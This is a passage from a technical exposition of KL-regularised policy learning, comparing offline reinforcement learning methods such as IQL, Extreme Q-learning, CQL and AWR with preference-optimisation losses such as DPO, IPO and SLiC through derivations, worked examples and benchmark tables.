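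In the three-reply example, the average Q-value is 0.7. The expectile is 0.98 at τ = 0.7, 1.5 at τ = 0.9 and 1.94 at τ = 0.99, approaching the maximum of 2. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value achievable using only actions that the behaviour policy might take. Optimisation is harder at higher τ, so they tune τ.

A second loss fits the Q-values:

E[(r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a))²].

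This one uses an ordinary average because the next state s′ may depend on chance. An upper expectile of r + γV(s′) would give an action credit for a lucky outcome that it may not produce again. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses a simpler method that can make this error. It learns no separate Q-function and uses V(s′) − V(s) as the advantage for AWR, acknowledging that this estimate is too optimistic when transitions are random.

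Once IQL has learned its values, it trains a policy to imitate the actions in the data, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/β). The policy doesn't affect the values. Because of this separation, IQL doesn't exactly solve the many-step KL-regularised problem. Its values approximate the best return within the data with no KL penalty, and IQL uses β only when extracting the policy.

### Extreme Q-learning

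Extreme Q-learning fits the soft value directly, and so stays closer to the original problem. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, use the same Q-value loss as IQL but fit V by minimising

E[exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) − (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β − 1]

over logged actions. Setting the derivative with respect to V(s) to zero gives E[exp((Q − V)/β)] = 1, so

V(s) = β log E[exp(Q(s, a)/β)].

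This is the soft value from the soft Bellman equations. With this V, the imitation weights exp((Q − V)/β) average to exactly 1 in every state, so there is no normaliser Z(s) to drop.

The name comes from extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of maxima. Repeatedly taking the largest of several noisy estimates produces skewed errors. Garg and colleagues found that a Gumbel distribution, the usual model for maxima, fitted the errors of a trained critic better than a normal distribution. Their loss is the maximum likelihood loss for Gumbel errors.

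The exponential makes the loss difficult to optimise. At β = 0.1, the loss is 9 for a Q-value that is 1 below V and about 22,000 for one that is 1 above, so a single overestimated action can dominate an update. Garg and colleagues list better stability as future work, and *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) pursues it with a polynomial approximation.

The methods covered so far differ as follows:

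| Method | Whose values set the weights | How it learns them | Does it evaluate unlogged actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | The behaviour policy | Recorded returns | No |
| AWAC | The current policy | Bootstrapping through the policy's next action | Yes |
| MPO | The current policy | Bootstrapping from past data | Yes |
| IQL | Nearly the best policy within the data | Upper expectile of logged actions | No |
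| Extreme Q-learning | The Gibbs policy | Exponential loss on logged actions | No |

### Methods that do not use the closed form

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and co-authors introduced in 2020, changes the critic instead. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

λ (E[Q(s, a) for a from π] − E[Q(s, a) for a from μ]).

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours and raises those of logged actions. If Q can take any value for each action, the Q that minimises the loss is the usual target minus (λ/2)(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1). The deduction is largest for actions that the policy chooses much more often than they appear in the data.

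In the earlier clinic example, only 4 of 904 patients got treatment C, and its estimated recovery rate was 75%. If the policy always gives C, the penalty with λ = 0.01 lowers C's estimate to −0.38. The policy then moves to treatment A, and the penalty on C shrinks. The two effects balance when about 6% of patients get C and the rest get A. This back-and-forth between policy and critic can make training unstable.

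The penalty is related to the KL term. Garg and colleagues show that replacing the squared error with their exponential loss produces a similar conservative update, which subtracts β log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s)).

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, adds a penalty to the policy's objective and leaves the critic's training unchanged. For a policy that outputs one action π(s) per state, it maximises Q(s, π(s)) minus a multiple of the squared distance between π(s) and the logged action. Training follows the critic's slope, so the policy can move towards a better action that isn't in the data, or towards one whose value the critic overestimates. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) presents this kind of loss as an alternative to AWR for getting a policy from IQL's values.

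### When one improvement step matches critic regularisation

AWR improves the behaviour policy once and CQL improves its policy many times with a penalised critic, but the two approaches can lead to the same policy. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) prove this for particular versions of each approach in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*.

In their version, the policy maximises the average of log Q. A critic penalty with coefficient λ = 1 then converges to

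Q(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) μ(a|s) / π(a|s),

where Q^μ is the behaviour policy's Q-value. If the new policy doubles an action's probability, its value in the critic halves. Taking the logarithm and averaging over π gives

E[log Q^μ(s, a)] − KL(π || μ).

This is also the objective for one improvement step with a KL penalty, where the reward is log Q^μ and the temperature is 1. The solution is therefore proportional to μ(a|s) Q^μ(s, a).

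The result holds under strict conditions:

- States and actions are finite, and the algorithm stores a separate value for each pair.
- Rewards are positive, and the algorithm computes its bootstrapping targets exactly.
- The critic uses a cross-entropy loss instead of a squared error, and the penalty applies to log(Q + 1) instead of Q.
- The penalty coefficient is exactly 1, training reaches equilibrium, and the policy uses only actions that the behaviour policy might take.

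Eysenbach and colleagues also name deterministic dynamics as an assumption, and they give a variant for smaller coefficients that needs an extra regularisation mechanism.

In small grid worlds that met the conditions, the two methods' action probabilities agreed almost perfectly. Standard CQL doesn't meet the conditions, but with λ = 10 it made the same mistakes as one-step learning in a grid world designed to expose them. With λ = 0.1 it behaved like ordinary Q-learning. One-step learning underestimated its policy's return on all four robot locomotion datasets tested, while CQL overestimated it on two, even though underestimation is supposed to be a theoretical advantage of CQL. Results on tasks that require stitching show that the practical methods are still not interchangeable.

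### Benchmark results from 2021 to 2023

D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots, scored so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The averages below come from results reported by Kostrikov et al. and Garg et al. Locomotion covers nine datasets, many of which contain good runs. AntMaze covers six datasets in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no good runs to copy.

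| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 52 | 17 |
| AWAC | 50 | 18 |
| One-step learning with exponential weights | 76 | 21 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 27 |
| CQL | 78 | 51 |
| IQL | 77 | 63 |
| Extreme Q-learning | 81 | 64 |

One-step learning nearly matches CQL and IQL on locomotion but does far worse on AntMaze. IQL uses the same kind of weighted imitation as one-step learning, so its advantage on AntMaze comes mainly from better value estimates. Kostrikov and colleagues found a similar difference in a toy maze with one optimal path and 99 random ones, where the behaviour policy's values became indistinguishable from noise far from the goal, while IQL's stayed close to the optimal values.

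Extreme Q-learning's clearest gain was on three kitchen tasks with a robot arm, where it averaged 67 and IQL averaged 53. These figures come from using the same settings for every task in a group. Tuning each task separately raised Extreme Q-learning's AntMaze average to 70, but that score can't be fairly compared with those of methods that weren't tuned this way.

### Newer ways to extract a policy

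As value learning improved, researchers looked more closely at how to extract a policy from the learned values. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reports that the choice of extraction method often limits performance more than value learning does, and it recommends methods that follow the critic's gradient, such as TD3+BC.

Another method uses the Q-values only to choose actions, after the policy is trained. It trains a network to imitate all the logged actions equally, samples N actions from it in each state and takes the one with the highest Q-value. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of N, so the KL from the imitation policy is at most log N. *Value Flows* (2025) therefore treats the procedure as an implicit KL constraint. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it because it takes little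 compute to scale, but acknowledges that gradient-based extraction may work better.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared this reranking with policies trained on a critic's output, using 30 goal-reaching tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark of simulated mazes, object handling and puzzles. Plain imitation succeeded about 14% of the time. A policy trained alongside an IQL critic reached 48%, and reranking an imitation policy's actions with an IQL critic reached 68%. Reranking with a simple Q-learning critic that had no protection against unlogged actions still reached about 61%.

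Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage to a feedback loop in which the policy moves towards actions the critic overrates, and the critic then spreads the errors. That can't be the whole explanation for IQL, whose standard critic is trained without the policy. Much of the gain seems to come from comparing candidate actions when the robot acts. On a puzzle task, the jointly trained policy succeeded 32% of the time with one action per step, and up to 72% when the critic could choose among several actions sampled from that policy. The imitation policy reached 78% with 16 candidates. Adding more candidates eventually lowers the success rate. On a block-moving task, it fell from 77% with four candidates to 62% with 32, because a larger sample is more likely to include an action that the critic overrates.

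### Weaknesses of weighted imitation

Exponential weights can concentrate training on very few examples. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each example's weight, is a standard measure of this. If advantages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a million logged actions have an effective sample size of about 370,000 at a temperature of β = 1, 18,000 at β = 0.5 and 120 at β = 1/3. At a low temperature, if the largest advantages are estimation errors, the policy mostly learns to imitate overestimated actions.

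Capping the weights limits the damage from very large ones, but it also changes the policy that training aims for. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100 and use the equivalent of β = 0.1 on AntMaze. Every action with an advantage above 0.46 then gets the same weight, so training no longer favours the best of these actions over the rest.

Weighted imitation also has no direct way to discourage an action. *OGPO* (2026) says a policy update should make high-advantage actions more likely and low-advantage actions less likely. Exponential weights are always positive, so weighted imitation copies even the worst logged action, though with a small weight. That action's probability falls only when better examples raise the probability of other actions. In the three-reply example, "No" still has a weight of 0.50, and its probability falls because the other replies have larger weights.

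With continuous states, the same state rarely appears twice. If a state has one logged action, a fully flexible network fits the data best by copying that action, whether its weight is 0.01 or 100. The weights help only when the network generalises across similar states with different logged actions. A policy gradient, by contrast, multiplies the gradient of log π(a|s) by the advantage, so a negative advantage lowers the action's probability even if the data contains no better action in a similar state.

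A policy trained to copy logged actions doesn't necessarily stay near them. Lin and colleagues defined a region containing about 95% of an imitation policy's actions. An advantage-weighted policy chose actions outside it 31% of the time, compared with 17% for a TD3-style policy and 7% for plain imitation. The advantage-weighted policy's training targets were all logged actions, so the drift presumably came from how the network interpolated between a few heavily weighted examples.

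Finally, the best logged action in a state limits what the policy can learn there. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to raise that limit by searching near each logged action for one with a higher Q-value. The policy then imitates the improved actions, with the usual exponential weights, so it again depends on the critic's Q-value estimates for actions that are not in the data.

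## How does preference learning train towards the same policy?

Weighted imitation copies each logged action with a weight computed from rewards or Q-values. A preference dataset contains no rewards, only choices between two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore inverts the Gibbs formula to express the unknown reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to the choices.

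### Deriving the DPO loss

Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, and π* is the Gibbs policy for that reward. Let y_w be the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. Each response's reward is its implicit reward under π* plus β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other removes β log Z(x) and leaves β times the difference between the two log-ratios. For any policy π, we can write that difference as

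ρ = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

When π = π*, the Bradley–Terry probability of the labeller's choice is therefore σ(βρ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Since π* is unknown, DPO puts the policy being trained in its place and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

L = −E[log σ(βρ)].

Each term uses four numbers, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. Training doesn't require sampling new responses, fitting a separate reward model or estimating Z.

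If the policy can take any form, the average loss for a pair is lowest when σ(βρ) equals the true preference probability. The Gibbs policy meets this condition for every pair. In the three-reply example at β = 1, it has ρ = 2 when a labeller chooses "Yes, now" over "No", so σ(βρ) = 0.88.

This is the same maximum-likelihood loss that developers use to train a reward model, except that the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), replaces the output of a separate network. If the model can represent every policy, this substitution loses no generality, because each class of equivalent rewards contains one of this form.

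### What each update does

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(−βρ) (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))].

A training step against this gradient pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The factor σ(−βρ) is the weight on the pair. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so ρ is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected response's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower.

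The weights also determine where training stops. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer "Yes, now" to "No" and 12% prefer the reverse. When the implicit reward for "Yes, now" is 2 higher than for "No", each majority label has a weight of 0.12 and each minority label has a weight of 0.88. The total effects of the two groups, 0.88 × 0.12 and 0.12 × 0.88, then cancel out. Without the weights, the majority's effect would always be larger, at 0.88 to 0.12, and the gap between the rewards would grow without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could cause the language model to degenerate.

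### What the comparisons determine

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, and only between responses that labellers compared directly or through a chain of comparisons. If labellers compared A with B and B with C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences.

Suppose labellers in the three-reply example compare only "No" and "Yes, now". At β = 1, the loss is lowest when "Yes, now" is 2.96 times as likely as "No". The Gibbs policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) has this ratio, but so does (0.025, 0.900, 0.075), which gives "Yes, later" 90% of the probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that there can be infinitely many solutions when the data never include a response that the reference policy can give.

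In the second policy, the preferred reply has a probability of 0.075, down from 0.2 under the reference. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, the DPO loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference. Poor coverage can cause this drop, and it would also make a separate reward model's reward for "Yes, later" a guess.

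### When preferences are nearly deterministic

If labellers always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their preferences only with an infinite reward difference. The Gibbs policy then gives the rejected response zero probability for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

Small datasets can produce this problem even when people disagree. If 80% of labellers prefer a response, three labels will all favour it about 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed preference rate for each pair is either 0% or 100%.

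Azar and colleagues argue that classic RLHF is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. Early stopping can help, but they propose changing the objective instead.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with a win rate, the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes μ to be the reference policy and describes IPO as the usual RLHF objective with a different reward. Two win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the optimal policy can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

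The IPO loss comes from a regression. For two responses y and y′ drawn from μ, the target for the difference in their log-ratios is 1/β if y wins and 0 if it loses. Each labelled pair supplies two examples, one in each order, and averaging their squared errors gives

½[(ρ − 1/β)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

IPO therefore trains ρ towards 1/(2β). Suppose there are only two responses, each has a probability of 0.5 under both the reference and μ, and labellers always prefer the first. DPO drives the first response's probability to 1 for every β. IPO gives it a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. In a small experiment with three actions and one consistent label for each pair, Azar and colleagues found that DPO always converged to the top action, while IPO's policy stayed spread out when β was large.

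IPO changes the target policy. In the three-reply example, the replies' win rates against the reference are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. At β = 1, these give the Gibbs policy (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), which is much closer to the reference than DPO's (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Values of β are therefore not comparable between the two methods. The win rates also depend on which policy generates the replies used for comparison, whereas Bradley–Terry reward differences do not.

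*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting the same target margin for every pair, which is too large for close calls and too small for clear ones. IPO does set the same target for each labelled example, but when labellers disagree about a pair, their labels set targets of opposite sign. If a fraction p of labellers prefer the first of two responses, the best value of ρ for that pair alone is (2p − 1)/(2β), which is zero for an even split. The criticism therefore applies most when each pair has only one label and the network doesn't average over similar pairs.

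A fixed margin can also leave the reference policy's ranking errors in place, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains. If the reference is 1,000 times as likely to give the rejected response as the chosen one, a policy that reaches IPO's target at β = 0.1 is still about 7 times as likely to give the rejected response. A KL penalty is partly intended to have this effect, since the Gibbs policy also preserves some of the reference's preferences.

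### One family of losses

DPO and IPO both compare log-ratio differences with labels, but they use different loss functions. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place both in a family of losses of the form E[f(βρ)], where ρ is the log-ratio difference and f is the loss function. They treat reward modelling as binary classification, predicting which response wins. Statisticians have developed many convex losses for binary classification, and each can serve as f in a preference learning method.

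Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) corresponds to the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. In the table, z stands for βρ, and each number shows how strongly a loss pushes z upwards. A negative number means the loss pushes z back down.

| Loss | f(z) | Push at z = −2 | Push at z = 0 | Push at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
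| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The logistic and exponential losses keep falling as z grows, so consistent labels send z to infinity. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are flat once z reaches 1, and the squared loss rises again beyond 1, which pulls z back. (Tang and colleagues scale β so that IPO's target for ρ is 1/β instead of 1/(2β).) The exponential loss has its largest gradients on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, so mislabelled pairs could have a large influence.

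Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising any of these losses is the Gibbs policy for the reward function that minimises the same loss. The formula for the policy is therefore the same for every loss, but the reward in it can differ. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to a constant. The squared loss recovers the win rate against μ, up to scale and a constant, even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold. Tang and colleagues also require f to slope downwards at zero, so that training starts by favouring the chosen response.

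The hinge loss in the table differs from the original method. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to plain log-probabilities, without dividing by a reference policy:

max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_t|x).

Here δ is the margin, and the last term keeps the policy close to the supervised model by training it on a target response y_t. This saves memory because training doesn't need a second copy of the model, but the loss doesn't come from the Gibbs formula. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) modified SLiC to make it the hinge-loss counterpart of DPO.

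Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using an 11-billion-parameter model to rank its samples. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model 66% of the time. But its summaries were slightly longer, and the two models performed similarly after controlling for length. Training directly on comparisons of other models' summaries also worked well, but the trained model's summaries kept getting longer, and the researchers had to choose a good checkpoint.

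Tang and colleagues also examine how these losses keep the policy near the reference. For small ρ, a smooth loss is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) β E[ρ] + ½ f″(0) β² E[ρ²].

The first-order term favours chosen responses, and the second-order term penalises moving the log-ratios apart. Near the reference policy, every smooth loss with positive curvature therefore behaves like IPO with a rescaled β. At the same β, the squared loss in the table regularises twice as strongly as the logistic loss. After Tang and colleagues tuned β for each variant, the variants performed similarly on a summarisation task.

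*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO includes the KL constraint implicitly through the reference model. This is true of the derivation, but the second-order term averages over pairs in the dataset, while the KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses. The two policies that fit the comparison between "No" and "Yes, now" equally well both have ρ = 2, and therefore the same E[ρ²], but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.32 and 0.84.

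### Changing the penalty

The substitution that produces DPO also works for other penalties. An f-divergence measures how far π is from π_ref by averaging a convex function of their probability ratio:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), with f(1) = 0.

This f is separate from the loss function in the previous section. Taking f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive the reward that corresponds to the optimal policy π*:

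r(x, y) = β f′(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant comes from requiring the probabilities to add to one. It cancels when two responses are compared, so f′(π/π_ref) can replace the log-ratio in the DPO loss. For the reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO again.

The substitution is valid under three conditions: the reference gives every response a positive probability, f′ is invertible, and f′ is not defined at zero. The third condition matters because probabilities can't be negative. If the best policy gives a response zero probability, this constraint adds a term to the formula for the response's reward that differs between responses and doesn't cancel. For the reverse KL, the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so the best policy gives every response some probability. Total variation and the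 chi-squared divergence fail the third condition, so a chi-squared penalty needs separate treatment.

The choice of penalty affects how varied the policy's replies are. In the three-reply example at β = 0.1, "No" keeps a probability of about five in a billion under the reverse KL and 2.5% under the forward KL. Wang and colleagues likewise report that changing the divergence lets developers trade reward against diversity in the generated text.

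The reference policy can change too. Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, applies the DPO loss without preference labels, treating human-written answers as chosen and the previous model's answers as rejected. The previous model is also the reference. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) adds a second KL penalty for moving away from the original base model. If the two penalties have weights α and 1 − α, their sum equals, up to a constant, a single KL penalty towards a policy proportional to π_prev^α × π_base^(1−α). Only the reference policy in the DPO loss therefore changes. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, the added penalty helped on some tasks.

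### Is DPO equivalent to reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning?

Under ideal conditions, DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy. This requires several assumptions:

- Both methods use the same comparisons, reference policy and β.
- The comparisons determine the reward of every response that the reference policy can give, up to a constant per prompt.
- The best-fitting rewards are finite.
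- The reward model can represent the best-fitting reward, and the policy class contains the Gibbs policy for it.
- Training finds the exact optimum, both for DPO and for each stage of RLHF.

Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimiser. This holds even when real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because both methods fit the same approximation to those preferences.

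Rafailov and colleagues' experiments show why exact optimisation matters. They trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. No method could beat an exact optimiser of the true reward on that trade-off, so PPO must have fallen short of the optimum.

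The data also often don't match the assumptions. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations whose responses came from an unknown language model. They had no supervised model for the task, so they fine-tuned another model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference policy. This brings the reference policy closer to the data, but doesn't ensure that the comparisons cover everything the policy can write.

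### When the policy class is too small

The requirement that the policy class contain the Gibbs policy is hard to satisfy. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so it can't represent every possible policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limitation can make DPO worse than no training, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

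The example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1, in that order, so making the middle response more likely makes the best one less likely.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. Labellers correctly prefer the middle response, and DPO fits their labels by setting βθ to about 1. The best response then loses probability, although no labeller judged it bad. The table shows approximate results at β = 10.

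| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.333 | 1.017 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.348 | 0.319 | 0.333 | 1.014 |
| DPO, mostly best against middle | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.333 | 1.017 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.968 |

If the policy could represent the true reward, it could fit every comparison, so the number of each type wouldn't matter. When it can't, DPO finds the closest implicit reward, and the number of comparisons of each type determines which errors count most. RLHF instead weights responses by how often the policy gives them. The reference policy here already covers every response equally, so more even coverage wouldn't solve the problem.

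Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, to account for reward differences that the policy can't represent. To stop these numbers from also accounting for differences that the policy can represent, a penalty keeps them uncorrelated, under the reference policy, with every direction in which a small parameter change could move the policy. In the example, RLHF's policy has implicit rewards of about 0.5, −0.5 and 0 for the best, middle and worst responses. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. AuxDPO can therefore fit every comparison and still learn RLHF's policy, whichever comparisons are most common.

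They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25% correctly, compared with 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. These results support AuxDPO, but they don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's weaker result, because AuxDPO's additional variables also change how training fits noisy labels. The theory covers only large β, where the policy stays close to the reference.

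### When the reward model is too small

RLHF has an advantage in the three-response example because its reward model can represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods when either model class may be too limited. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

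| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not contain it | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

When the reward model is limited, RLHF loses information before reinforcement learning begins, while DPO can fit the optimal policy directly. RLHF has the advantage if the policy class is limited instead, because it still learns the right reward and finds the best policy available, whereas DPO can fall short of that policy. Collecting new comparisons during DPO training doesn't always close this gap, even with a sampling method designed to make DPO's updates resemble RLHF's.

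RLHF and DPO perform equally when the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly. In the three-response example, such a reward model would have to score one of the best and middle responses as far above the worst response as it scores the other below it, so RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model as the true reward. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO did better. Online DPO also did better when they limited both, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy.

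Developers often make the reward model smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite an early OpenAI RLHF system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. The smaller reward model isn't necessarily more limited, because it only has to score finished responses, while the policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which can be harder to represent.

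## If the target is the same, where do the methods differ?

Each family of methods uses a different measure of how far the current policy is from the Gibbs policy π*. All of these measures are lowest at π*, but they can rank imperfect policies differently. The methods also need different data and handle the normaliser differently.

### Four measures of error

Suppose the reference policy also produced the data, as is usual in offline reinforcement learning.

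- Weighted imitation, as in AWR, minimises KL(π* || π). It mainly penalises the policy for neglecting responses that π* favours.
- A regularised policy gradient, as in PPO with a KL penalty, minimises KL(π || π*). It mainly penalises the policy for giving responses that π* avoids.
- Log-ratio regression minimises the average of (log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x))² over the data. Giving a response ten times too often counts as much as giving it ten times too rarely.
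- DPO predicts which response in a pair the labeller chose. It is least sensitive to errors on lopsided pairs, because the predicted preference is close to 0 or 1 either way.

All four methods lead to π* if the network can represent it, the data include every response the reference policy can give, and training finds the exact minimum with unlimited data. DPO also needs preference labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model for the same reward.

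Even then, the methods update the policy differently. Let w be the factor by which π* multiplies a response's reference probability. At the start of training, weighted imitation pushes each response up or down in proportion to w − 1, while the policy gradient and the regression push in proportion to log w. The two are nearly equal when w is close to 1, as it is when β is large. If π* makes a response ten times as likely, the pushes are 9 and 2.3. If π* makes it a tenth as likely, they are −0.9 and −2.3. Weighted imitation therefore pushes good responses up more, and bad ones down less, than the other two methods do.

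### When the network cannot represent the target

This difference can change the outcome of training. In the three-reply example, suppose the rewards for "No", "Yes, later" and "Yes, now" are 1, 0 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The network can change how often it starts with "Yes", but not how often it then continues with "later" (60%) or "now" (40%). The average reward for starting with "Yes" is therefore 0.8, less than the 1 for "No".

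At β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy outputs "Yes" 75% of the time and nearly always continues with "now", which the network can't do. The table shows what each method would learn from unlimited data drawn from the reference policy. The net score is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence.

| Method | Chance of "Yes" | Expected reward | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
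| Weighted imitation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.783 |
| Regularised policy gradient | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.910 |
| Regression with a fitted constant | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.910 |
| Regression with the exact normaliser | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.910 |

Weighted imitation copies the Gibbs policy's 75% rate of "Yes" replies, but it ends up worse than no training because most of its "Yes" replies continue with "later". The policy gradient maximises the net score, so it gets the best one the network can reach.

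Regression with a fitted constant matches the policy gradient only because "later" and "now" are as common in the data as in the network's own replies. If every "Yes" in the data continued with "now", a network trained by this regression would produce "Yes" 88% of the time. DPO would give the same result if labellers compared only "Yes, now" with "No". Using the exact normaliser doesn't help here, because its targets, on average, require the network to make both "Yes" and "No" less likely, which is impossible.

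### Four ways to handle the normaliser

Weighted imitation can drop the normaliser, because doing so changes only how much each prompt counts. A policy gradient can ignore it too, since a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt averages out of the gradient. A regression on single responses can't leave it out, because a wrong constant changes its target policy.

One solution is to compare two responses, which cancels the constant. As with DPO, pairs then determine only the ratio of two probabilities, whereas an exact normaliser would determine each probability. For example, take the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1, and suppose the data contain only "No" and "Yes, now". Regression with the exact normaliser sets their probabilities to 0.179 and 0.529, which leaves 0.292 for "Yes, later".

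Another solution is to learn the normaliser with a value network. Zhang describes a simple version for tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A network predicts p, the probability that the data-generating policy succeeds on a prompt, and the soft value is β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)). The network has to be trained on data other than the responses it helps score, because if it has memorised their outcomes, the learning signal can vanish.

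A third option is to sample several responses to the same prompt, average exp(r/β) and take the logarithm. The samples can miss rare high rewards that would dominate the average. With only one sample, the estimate equals that sample's reward, so the first update doesn't change the model.

Finally, a method can replace the soft value with something easier to calculate, such as the average reward. Several practical losses do this.

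### KLPO fits the constant along with the policy

KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO) is Zhang's framework for log-ratio regression. It uses the policy that generated the data, called the sampler and written μ, as the reference policy. The derivation has four steps:

1. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs formula gives β log(π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)) = r(x, y) − c(x), where c(x) is the soft value. There is one such equation for every response.
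2. Replacing π* with the policy being trained leaves an error in each equation. Training minimises the average of (βℓ − r + c)² over the sampler's responses, where ℓ = log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)).
3. Instead of calculating c, the method treats it as a free constant for each prompt. The best value is the average of r − βℓ over the data. The average of −ℓ is KL(μ || π), so c = E[r] + β KL(μ || π).
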